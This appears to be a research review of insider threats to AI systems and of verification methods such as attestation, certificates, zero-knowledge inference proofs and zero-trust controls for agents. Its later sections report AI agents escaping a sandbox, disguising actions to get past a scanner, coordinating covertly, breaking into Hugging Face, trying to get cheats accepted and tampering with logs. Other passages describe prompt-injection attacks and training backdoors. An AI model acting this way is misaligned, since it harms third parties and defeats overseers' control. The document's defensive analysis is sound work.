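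MITRE's public vulnerability record, *CVE 2026 20685* (2026), gives Apple's description of the attacker as someone in "a privileged network position" and names the PCC release that fixed the flaw. A network administrator at a data centre is more likely to have such a position than a stranger. Inspection exposed the mistake, and one clue was a validation function left empty in Apple's published source code. Attestation would not have exposed it, because the mistake was part of the approved software.

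Dittmar and colleagues examined the other end of the connection, the software on phones and Macs. They confirmed that it uses Apple's published protocol, but their experiments with tokens turned up several differences between the documentation and the service:

- A one-time token worked between two and five times.
- PCC accepted a one-time token from one device with a long-lived token from another, although Apple's documentation says it checks that they belong together.
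- PCC accepted long-lived tokens with an invalid signature, although the published source code includes a signature check.

These flaws mostly weaken Apple's ability to limit abuse of the service, and none let the researchers read another person's request. The missing signature check is still worrying because it shows that the service can behave differently from its published source code. Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds, so researchers can't confirm that the source code they read produced the software in the log. They have to analyse the compiled programs, which takes much more work. After the researchers reported their findings, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

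Apple also commissions audits of how it sets up, verifies and protects its nodes. It issues a new report every quarter, and the one for April 2026 covers the preceding 12 months. The auditor expressly gives no assurance about Apple's AI services, so a customer can't use these audits to determine whether a particular release handles prompts properly.

The study by Dittmar and colleagues comes closest to independent evidence because German public funds paid for it. The auditor works for Apple, and Sentry's researcher received a reward from Apple, although a bounty gives researchers a reason to find faults. All this work tests whether PCC can resist misuse, but it doesn't measure how often Apple's employees tried to read requests before or after PCC was introduced.

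### Google's data centres and Google's technology

According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), PCC ran only on Apple's chips and within Apple's infrastructure until 2026. In June, Apple announced that it would also run the most demanding tasks on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. Apple built the new generation of its own models with technology behind Google's Gemini models.

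The move adds Google's administrators and technicians to the insiders PCC must keep out. Physical access is a particular concern because the new servers use Intel TDX, from which the TEE.fail attack extracted secret keys. For its own servers, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each machine, and an outside observer monitors the checks before the machine enters service.

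For the Google servers, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of all the hardware, which could help expose a thief who uses keys from a machine outside the fleet. Where a compromised component could leak customers' data, Apple also requires attestation to use hardware from at least two independent vendors. A technician who extracted Intel's keys would still have to defeat another company's check.

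Apple alone approves the software for these servers, so Google's staff can't substitute their own. But not all the protections were in place at the start. Apple said in June that it would phase them in during a summer preview. It also promised to publish the software for inspection, as it does for its own servers.

Other companies, including Cohere, sell products based on parts of the same idea. Apple claims that nobody had previously combined the available techniques into a complete system that could work worldwide, but this is its own judgement of its competitors.

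### What PCC leaves unprotected

None of Apple's five requirements concerns the theft of model weights. A researcher who trains a model at Apple may have a copy before it reaches a node, and an engineer with access to chip designs could copy them as Ding copied Google's. Neither would need to use PCC. The encrypted memory on Google's servers may help hide Apple's weights from Google's staff, but it does not restrict Apple's own employees.

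Sabotage of a model is harder to prevent. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that studied hidden backdoors in AI models. A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. The report's survey of threats includes insiders. PCC would stop only some of the ways an insider could plant a backdoor.

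Apple protects model files against alteration in the same way as code, so an administrator should not be able to swap the model on a running node. This protection would not stop an employee who plants a backdoor during training, because Apple would sign the finished model, the node would pass attestation, and phones would send requests to it. PCC is therefore a safeguard against an administrator who wants to read prompts, but not against a researcher who sabotages the model before its release.

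Outside inspection is also less likely to catch a backdoor than an ordinary software flaw. Dittmar and colleagues note that the models behind PCC are not openly accessible, and Apple's research tools run demonstration models. Even full access might not be enough, because Reese and colleagues found that statistical analysis of weights works poorly on large, complex models and that searching for the trigger takes a lot of computing power. They consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

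## Signed certificates and cryptographic proofs of AI computation

EQTY Lab sells a product called Verifiable Compute that lets organisations keep signed records of their own AI work, whereas Apple's public log covers only Apple's service. EQTY Lab launched the product in December 2024 with Intel and NVIDIA, whose chips provide the TEEs in which it runs.

### From hash to certificate

EQTY Lab's launch announcement (2024) compares the product to a notary that records every data object and piece of code used to train or run a model. Morrison, an EQTY Lab employee, adds in the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* that the record also covers where the work ran and who ran it.

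Suppose a hospital engineer trains an existing model further on patient scans. The announcement, the talk and Hedera's *Bringing trust to AI on next generation hardware from NVIDIA and Intel* (2025), a case study from the network whose ledger holds the timestamps, together suggest the following steps:

1. The software computes cryptographic hashes of the scans, the training code and the starting model.
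2. The job runs inside a TEE, and a key in the hardware signs an attestation of the software there.
3. The software hashes the finished model. When the hospital tests that model, the same hash appears as an input in the record of the test, so an auditor can trace a test score back to the scans.
4. The hashes and other details go into a manifest, a structured text file that contains neither the scans nor the model. Hedera's ledger timestamps the manifest, which makes it hard to backdate.
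5. An auditor or customer checks the certificate in a web browser.

The announcements do not specify who holds the key that signs the finished certificate. An insider with that key, such as a hospital administrator, might be able to sign a false record, and the ledger would timestamp it like any other. The attestations inside the certificate are harder to forge, but they depend on Intel TDX, from which TEE.fail extracted signing keys.

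Verifiable Compute can also halt a job that fails a mandatory control, using what EQTY Lab calls a governance gate, which can alert the company's other software. The hospital might, for example, allow training only on datasets whose hashes are on an approved list. If an engineer added a different dataset, the job would fail the check. She could still copy the approved scans to an ordinary computer and train a model there with no gate. The lack of a certificate for that model would stop her only if she needed the hospital to accept it.

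### What EQTY Lab has claimed

In July 2025, EQTY Lab (2025) announced a version for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and claimed performance gains of "over 400,000x" over "conventional methods". It did not name the methods, the task or the machines it compared. Hedera repeats the figure and describes the comparison only as "conventional cryptographic methods". The most likely candidate is zero-knowledge proofs, since Morrison contrasted her company's product with other technology that needs much more computation. She said the product's overhead is 10% of the computing it records. That figure is more useful to a buyer, but she did not explain how EQTY Lab measured it.

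Morrison also showed a certificate for MindEye 2, a medical-imaging model used in research on brain-computer interfaces. It let an auditor confirm the model's test results without repeating the work or seeing the underlying data. This is good evidence that the record-keeping can work on a real research project, although EQTY Lab ran the demonstration itself. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a similar academic prototype that runs safety tests inside a TEE, so that users can check that the model they are talking to passed.

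There is much less evidence from customers. EQTY Lab said in December 2024 that it had delivered the product to unnamed "first clients". The July 2025 announcement names SCAN, a British cloud company that supplied the Blackwell machines for development, and the consulting firm Accenture, which "will be testing and deploying" the product. Hedera's November 2025 case study states both that EQTY Lab has launched Verifiable Compute and that the launch will come in 2026.

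None of these accounts includes an outside audit, measured results from a customer or a count of insider incidents. The only attack statistic, which EQTY Lab attributes to unnamed "recent studies", is that 91% of organisations have experienced attacks on their software supply chain. That figure shows how common these attacks are, not whether the product reduces them.

### Proving a calculation without trusting the chip

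A certificate of this kind is only as trustworthy as the hardware behind it. An ordinary log is even weaker evidence. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that a request log from Amazon's Bedrock service shows that a request took place, but not which weights produced the answer. A zero-knowledge proof can link an answer to the weights mathematically, without relying on trusted hardware. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system in which the provider sends a proof with each answer, and the user checks it against the published commitment to the weights.

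The mathematics has to make cheating nearly impossible while sparing the user from repeating the whole calculation. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, in which each result is a long sum. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the sumcheck protocol, which many provers use for such sums. Suppose the provider claims that

*v* = Σ *g*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ),

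where each *x*ᵢ is 0 or 1, so the sum has 2ⁿ terms, and *g* is a polynomial.

1. The provider adds up the terms over every variable except *x*₁. This leaves a polynomial in one variable, *g*₁, which it sends to the checker.
2. The checker confirms that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = *v*.
3. The checker picks a random number *r*₁. The provider must now show that the terms with *x*₁ set to *r*₁ add up to *g*₁(*r*₁). This new sum has half as many terms.
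4. After *n* rounds, a single value of *g* remains, which the checker compares with the committed data.

A provider with a false *v* has to send a false polynomial to pass step 2. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so the false polynomial will almost certainly differ from the true one at the random number the checker picks. If the checker draws from a set of |*F*| numbers, the provider's chance of passing with a false *v* is at most *nd*/|*F*|. For a sum of about a billion terms, *n* is 30. With *d* = 2 and |*F*| ≈ 2^124, the chance is below 2^−118. In practice, the provider derives the random numbers from a hash of its own messages, so the two sides don't need to interact in real time.

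Some steps in a model, such as turning scores into probabilities, are hard to express using only addition and multiplication. For these steps, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

Producing the proof takes the provider a lot of computing resources because the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation and uses a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a common fine-tuning method on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fitted on one GPU only because the prover handled one layer at a time.

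### Proving times in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. At that time, *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reported a proof for a toy model on a laptop, and the prover in *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) handled GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

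By November, two groups had published provers for much larger models. Anthropic and its academic and industry collaborators released FlashProve, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a prover from the company MoonMath.ai. The start-up Attestable had announced similar speeds in August.

| System | Model | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Jolt Atlas | nanoGPT, 0.25 million parameters | 14 seconds per proof |
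| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | 21.8 seconds per inference |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53–77 tokens a second |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second |

The last three systems each used a single GPU. FlashProve's speed is less surprising given that Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters per token. The code for Sable and FlashProve is public, so others can repeat the tests. Attestable has published no code and has not named its proof system, so noze considers its security claims impossible to check from outside.

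Producing these proofs still takes far more computation than producing the answers they cover. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve used 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Solberg gives a lower figure of 41 to 50 times for Sable, but his baseline is his own program for running the integer version of the model. He estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents.

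The new figures also make EQTY Lab's 400,000-fold claim plausible as a comparison with a slow prover. The VerInf time in the table, which comes from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), is about 5,700 times FlashProve's on the same model. If the two ran on similar hardware, VerInf would take roughly 400,000 to 530,000 times as long as an answer without a proof. FlashProve would take only about 65 to 85 times as long as a product with a 10% overhead. Both comparisons are between different tasks, since recording what ran does not prove that the arithmetic was right.

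A proof can also cover less than a customer might assume. Both new systems prove the computation of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results can change with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the most likely token of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version's most likely token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, though for two other models, scores on standard tests stayed within two percentage points of the originals'.

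FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far less than many real conversations need. According to Solberg, its default proof checks only one generated token and cannot detect a truncated reply. Sable checks the whole reply and where it ends, but each proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes and does not hide the model's weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) described an earlier industry prover as early-stage infrastructure, and Anthropic presents FlashProve as a research prototype.

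### Why the operator can still copy the model

A proof constrains what the provider can claim about an answer, but the provider needs the weights to make the proof. FlashProve's prover reads them into ordinary server memory and passes them through the GPU in pieces. An engineer who administers that server can copy the weights from memory without invalidating any proof. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an extension proposed by an independent researcher, explicitly assumes in its threat model that the provider has all the weights and keys, and considers only whether the provider can pass off a false answer.

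Adding a prover may even create new ways to steal a model. The prover needs its own machines and staff, so more people may be able to reach the weights. Solberg warns that a prover without zero knowledge, such as Sable, would also give away a private model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. Infobae reports that the time a proof takes could reveal something about the weights, a subtler risk that Anthropic left out of FlashProve's protections.

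Proofs also take up outbound bandwidth. A FlashProve proof is nearly 19 megabytes, so about 53,000 of them contain as much data as a one-terabyte model. A zero-knowledge proof includes random numbers chosen by the prover, so someone who controlled the prover could in principle choose numbers that encode pieces of the weights. Anthropic's researchers have tested checks on replies, but those checks would not cover proofs. A developer would have to count proofs towards its egress limit and protect the prover's source of random numbers.

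Proofs can catch one kind of insider, someone who tampers with answers. If an employee with server access replaces the model or edits its output, the proof should fail. Anthropic lists detecting a compromised server among FlashProve's possible uses.

### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's system instructions, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke the company's policies. Whoever made the change had bypassed the existing review process.

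The Decoder (2025) dates xAI's statement to 16 May. The company did not say who was responsible or how they avoided review, but its remedies included extra checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, which suggests that the person was an employee. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had blamed another unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

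xAI promised two other remedies. It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed, and it would publish Grok's system instructions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The monitoring team could shorten the next incident, though only after Grok had started giving bad answers. Publication lets outsiders criticise the official instructions. However, a file on GitHub does not control what the live service loads. An employee who edits the live instructions can leave the public copy untouched, and readers will go on reviewing the wrong text.

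### What a certificate would have shown

If xAI had been using a system like Verifiable Compute that recorded Grok's instructions as an input, the next record after the change would have contained a new hash, a time and the account responsible. An xAI investigator could have traced the change to the employee that morning, unless the employee had used someone else's account.

An outsider would have learned much less, because a new hash doesn't reveal whether someone has fixed a typing error or added a political message. Publishing the approved instructions as well would let anyone hash them and compare the result with the certificate. A mismatch would show that Grok was running on different instructions. Few people reading Grok's posts on X would check for a mismatch, but one journalist or researcher with an automatic checker would be enough to detect one.

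To block the change, xAI would have needed a rule such as loading instructions *p* only if their hash *H*(*p*) is on an approved list, and adding a hash to the list only after someone other than the author has signed it. The service could enforce this automatically, even at 3:15 a.m. with no one awake. It would have to check the hash every time it loaded instructions, since a check only at startup would miss later edits.

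Whether it would have worked in May 2025 depends on how the employee got around the review, which xAI has not explained.

| How the employee might have avoided review | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| Edited the live instructions directly | Blocks the change |
| Used an emergency override | Blocks it only if the override needs a second person too |
| Had the right to edit the approved list alone | Does not block it |
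| Persuaded a colleague to approve it unread | Does not block it |

In the last three cases, the certificate could be valid and show that Grok ran on listed instructions or under a permitted exception, so an automatic checker would not flag a problem. Most of the protection therefore comes from two-person authorisation, while the certificate links the approved text to the text in use. xAI could also have compared a plain hash with a list, without special hardware. The TEE adds protection against an administrator who can tamper with the comparison program.

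### What a proof would have shown

A proof that covers only the weights could have failed to detect the change to Grok, because the employee did not need to alter the model. The correct weights would still have produced the reply, but from different instructions. To detect the change, the commitment has to include the instructions too.

In Song's design, the provider commits to its weights, hidden instructions and other settings together, so a reply made with different instructions fails the check. A user with a verifier would see the failure when the proof arrived. This might be some time after the reply, because the design generates proofs in the background to avoid slowing the service. An employee who can publish a new commitment could include the altered instructions in it, so the provider would have to guard that power as carefully as the approved list.

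The design also lets somebody replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass at its default settings. Song chose this threshold to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, rather than insiders who want to spread a political message. Changing 40 words in a 100-word reply is more than enough to reverse its meaning. A stricter threshold of 10% is possible, but proving then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. So far, Song has reported a full proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which took 450 seconds of GPU time.

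A company could save money by proving only a random sample of replies. Suppose a future prover covered hidden instructions at FlashProve's cost and the company proved one reply in 10,000. This would add less than 1% to the GPU time that FlashProve's ratio takes as its baseline. If an employee altered the instructions for everybody, the chance that the sample would still include no altered reply after 50,000 of them is

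(1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 0.7%.

Random checks would therefore be suited to detecting a change like the one to Grok, as long as the employee couldn't predict which replies the company would check. They would do little to protect a single targeted customer. If the employee altered only 200 replies to one person, there would be about a 98% chance that the company checked none of them.

### Valid records of a poisoned model

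An insider who tampers with training can do more lasting damage than one who edits instructions, because the company cannot undo the change by restoring a text file. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list insiders among the main groups that might attempt such tampering. They describe both backdoors and secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty works towards an attacker's goals across many situations without needing a trigger. They think simple backdoors are already feasible, but that current models lack the abilities a sophisticated secret loyalty would require.

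The attacker may need very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If a training set had one billion documents, an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have about a 0.25% chance of seeing any of the 250.

If an employee adds these documents before anyone hashes the collection, the certificate will still be valid. A zero-knowledge proof of the training would be too, because the poisoned model is the correct result of running the approved code on the approved data.

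The result changes if the employee acts later.

| When the insider acts | What a certificate can do |
|---|---|
| Before the company approves the data | Nothing at the time |
| After approval, but before training | Reveal a changed dataset, and block the run if a rule requires a match |
| During training, by changing the code | Reveal unapproved code, and block it under a similar rule |
| After training, by replacing the model | Block its release if the service accepts only the recorded model |

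A certificate therefore narrows the period in which an insider can tamper unnoticed. Once the data is approved, she has to get past a matching rule, but until then she only has to get past whoever inspects the data. This makes it more important to guard against tampering by the people who collect and filter training data, whom companies may consider less sensitive than the engineers who handle weights.

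Good records also help after someone discovers poisoned documents. If the company kept a separate hash and the contributor's name for every document, an investigator could work out who added the 250 poisoned ones and which other models had trained on them. With only a single hash of the entire collection, the company could confirm that a stored copy was the one used, but would still have to search that copy for the poisoned documents.

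Proofs of training have not reached the scale of a full training run. Xia and colleagues report a system that took two to four minutes to prove one fine-tuning step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof about the finished model instead. An auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model scores on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, most of the work for a 512-token text took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained. The method could expose a developer who exaggerates a model's quality, but it would be unlikely to expose a backdoor, because the auditor would have to happen to choose a text containing the trigger.

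*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper about treaties between states, separates verifying which model, data and code were used from testing whether they have the required properties. Verification makes the tests more reliable because it prevents a developer from submitting a clean model for testing and then releasing a different one. But if the available tests can't find a well-hidden backdoor, an auditor will know exactly which model she tested without knowing whether it is safe.

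The same paper distinguishes declared computing from undeclared computing, which nobody has reported. An employee who trains a backdoored copy on unrecorded machines leaves no certificate to inspect. Baker and colleagues expect that people will probably be able to get around verification built into or attached to chips until there is substantial further research. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use now, although these depend on how many people know about the wrongdoing and how loyal they are to one another. An insider who poisons a dataset alone may have no accomplice to report her.

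## AI agents that act with valid credentials

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a database, an email account or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. The organisation that deploys it gives it credentials for the access it needs. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that agents call tools in long sequences without any one person approving each step. An agent can therefore misuse authorised access much as an employee can.

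An agent can make a mistake, such as misreading its task and deleting the wrong files. An attacker can also mislead it through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The attacker can then use the agent's account without stealing a password. An agent can also be misaligned and pursue a goal its operators did not intend, such as passing a test by cheating. Microsoft's *New tools and guidance* calls overprivileged, manipulated or misaligned agents "double agents".

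A policy decision point also has less information about agents than about people. According to Microsoft, agents usually provide no second login factor, device state or location, all of which zero-trust systems use to assess people.

### Two permitted tools

Suppose a company deploys an agent to answer complaints. The agent has its own identity and permitted tools for looking up customer records and sending email. A fraudster submits a complaint with a hidden instruction to email 500 customers' records to an outside address, and the agent obeys.

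A genuine agent has permission to read records and to send email. When it requests one and then the other, the policy decision point approves both, because the company wrote separate rules for each tool. Microsoft describes the same problem in an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent combine actions in ways that nobody authorised.

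The company could prevent this leak by letting the agent email only the address in the record it has just read. To apply this rule, the policy decision point must take into account what the agent has already done in the session. In a simpler design, the agent drafts a reply and an ordinary program sends it to the address on file, so the agent doesn't choose the recipient. Since the fraudster may also be a customer, the company should also limit each session to the record of the person who complained.

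Such rules become harder to write as an agent gets more tools. Four tools form 6 pairs, while 20 tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Microsoft recommends using software to analyse combined permissions, but someone still has to decide which combinations are dangerous.

### Attesting an agent's behaviour

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) proposes a zero-trust design for agents on shared scientific computing clusters, where a scheduler called Slurm assigns each researcher's jobs to machines. An agent inherits the permissions of the researcher who starts it, so if she works on three projects, an agent meant for one of them can read the files of all three.

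Their system, AEGIS, attests the agent's behaviour. Hardware attestation covers the software loaded into a machine, while AEGIS produces signed records of the files an agent opens, the addresses it contacts and the programs it starts. It works as follows:

1. Before the job starts, a profile sets out what the task permits: files and data volumes, network addresses, tools, running time and memory, and exchanges with other agents. The researcher can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model derive it from the task description.
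2. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.
3. A monitor in the core of each machine's operating system records the agent's file access, network connections and program launches.
4. Once a second, the monitor sends a signed bundle of this evidence to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks across agents and raises an alert if one writes to a file location that another soon reads.
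5. If the agent has broken the profile, AEGIS slows the job, removes its file access, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials, depending on the severity.

The verifier acts as the policy decision point, but it decides only after the agent has acted. The monitor records every file the agent opens but doesn't hold the request for approval. AEGIS can therefore stop misuse from continuing, but it can't prevent the first harmful step.

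Li and colleagues tested four attacks on a real machine and ran each three times.

| Attack | Data sent out before detection |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a shared data file | 68 bytes |
| Instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job | 50 bytes |
| Instructions returned by a compromised tool | 519 bytes |
| Two agents cooperating, one collecting data and the other sending it | 503 bytes |

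AEGIS detected every attack in every trial, after a median of about half a second. The delay was a result of the test setup, in which each attack started halfway through a one-second interval. With a ten-second interval, detection took five seconds.

Even these small amounts of data can matter, because a 256-bit encryption key takes up only 32 bytes. In a separate simulation, the same four attacks stole totals of 68, 50, 519 and 521 bytes. These totals suggest that in three of the four real-machine tests, the agent had sent everything it was going to send before the alarm. AEGIS would be more effective against a large theft, because at 100 megabits a second only about 6 megabytes can leave in half a second, a tiny part of a one-terabyte model.

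In the simulation, AEGIS caught all four attacks with every check switched on. It missed one when the researchers removed any one of these checks: volume limits, detection of sensitive files, comparison between agents, or a list of known injection phrases. The phrase list is off by default, so the default configuration would have caught three. A profile that restricted only file locations caught none. Conventional data loss prevention, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two, and behaviour analysis of each agent on its own caught none.

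AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total, but that is a small sample. A system that raised a false alarm in 39% of harmless workflows would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in six.

The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time at the one-second interval. In deliberately extreme tests, the monitor added 24% to the time for opening files and 28% to the time for reading them. In simulations of mixed work, the total overhead rose from 1.1% with 10 agents to 4.0% with 500.

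The researchers designed both the system and the attacks, and one of them works at NVIDIA, so these results need outside confirmation. All four attacks violated the profile, but a hijacked agent that leaked permitted files in small amounts to a permitted address would not. An insider who writes profiles could also write one that permits the theft. Li and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and they recommend human review where the stakes are high.

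### Guidance from Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic and Microsoft published zero-trust guidance for agents in 2026. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) introduces a guide with three tiers, from basic controls to those for organisations with the least tolerance for risk. *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), by the access-control vendor Pomerium, describes the controls in more detail and places attestation in the top tier. Microsoft's advice is spread over several documents, including *Apply zero-trust identity to agent networks*.

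| Control | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An identity rooted in cryptography | A separate identity and a named human owner for each agent |
| Credentials | Short-lived tokens, according to Pomerium | A stable identity, with extra privileges that expire when the task ends |
| Checks on actions | Permissions for each task, with controls on inputs and outputs | A fresh check by every tool on every call, and approval for actions such as deleting or exporting |
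| Isolation | Sandboxes, and protection of the agent's memory against poisoning | Approved lists of tools and network addresses for each agent |

Giving each agent its own identity keeps a compromised agent from using the other agents' permissions and lets an investigator see which agent acted. Short-lived credentials mainly hinder a thief who finds one later. They do less to restrict the agent itself, which can keep requesting new ones while its task runs.

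Checking each call addresses a weakness in chains of software. If a user trusts an agent and the agent trusts a tool, the user has in effect trusted the tool without checking it. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) suggests that the agent's platform exchange the user's token for a narrower, short-lived one intended only for that tool. Red Hat sells software for running such systems. The exchange limits what the tool can do in the user's name, but the complaints agent would still pass the checks, since it needs both of its tools.

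Microsoft also warns against relying on prompts to restrict an agent's actions. Even if the prompt includes an instruction such as "email only the customer", the email system will still accept a message from the agent to anyone.

### Whether zero trust is enough

Microsoft, which sells identity and security products, says that its principles for agents "aren't new" and that only their systematic application to AI is new. Diffuser's newsletter article *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* similarly treats "least agency" as a logical extension of the methods that companies already use for administrators' accounts. Least agency means limiting what an agent can do and how far it acts without human supervision.

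Anthropic, which sells AI agents and a security product, argues that zero-trust principles "need new shape" because traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions. Agentic Mesh's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* goes further and calls for a decision on authority for each agent, action, task and set of data. *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework*, from the Identity Defined Security Alliance, an identity-industry group, recommends controls on agents' behaviour while they run. It cites a survey in which more than two-thirds of organisations suspected that agents had reached data beyond their intended scope, though suspicions are weaker evidence than counted incidents.

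Much of this disagreement is about what to call zero trust. NIST's guideline already lets policies take behaviour and history into account, so a rule that stops the complaints agent from emailing strangers is consistent with it. A harder problem is that history helps only when behaviour is steady, and an agent that receives a different task every hour may have no normal pattern to compare with. A profile for each task, as in AEGIS, is a sensible replacement, but it goes well beyond what most companies have built. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by a practitioner who worked on zero trust in the US public sector, notes that most organisations are still in the early stages of applying zero trust to people.

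### A post to public GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, a task from a public competition. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the competition required participants to submit results on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a way around its sandbox and then posted its results publicly.

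OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same task. The harm was slight because the leaked training technique was for a public competition, but a leak of a valuable trade secret would have been just as hard to undo.

The conflicting instructions may explain why the model tried to post on GitHub, but they don't excuse its escape from the sandbox. The Slack rule was a line of text, and Microsoft warns against relying on text as a boundary. The sandbox enforced a boundary, but it had a flaw that earlier models had stopped before finding. A separate network control outside the sandbox or the lack of a GitHub credential might still have blocked the upload, though OpenAI does not say which account the model used.

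In another case, after a scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private answers, the model disguised its actions to get past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions was not enough. It paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, though it gave no counts. It judged the missed failures to be low in severity.

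In one of those misses, the model explored its owner's other machines without a good reason. It also tried to enter machines belonging to other employees, but ordinary access control stopped it.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI linked its own agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to break into software and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

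In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on an internal service for downloading software packages. They were supposed to work separately, but according to OpenAI's technical report, many of their workloads shared one credential for the service, so they could write notes there without exploiting any flaw. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet through the service, and an internal team had noticed.

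| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the package service |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the service offline after an outage and then fixes the flaws it has found |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents find another way to exchange messages and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
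| 19 July | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour. According to their findings, summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the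 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that there were more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

Many agents did not need to make this effort, even to cheat. According to OpenAI, they already had the answer the test required but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", while another, quoted in a cross-post of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, refused to take part.

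METR's investigation is the closest thing to independent evidence here. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and noze says they worked without payment. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

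### Which boundary was missing

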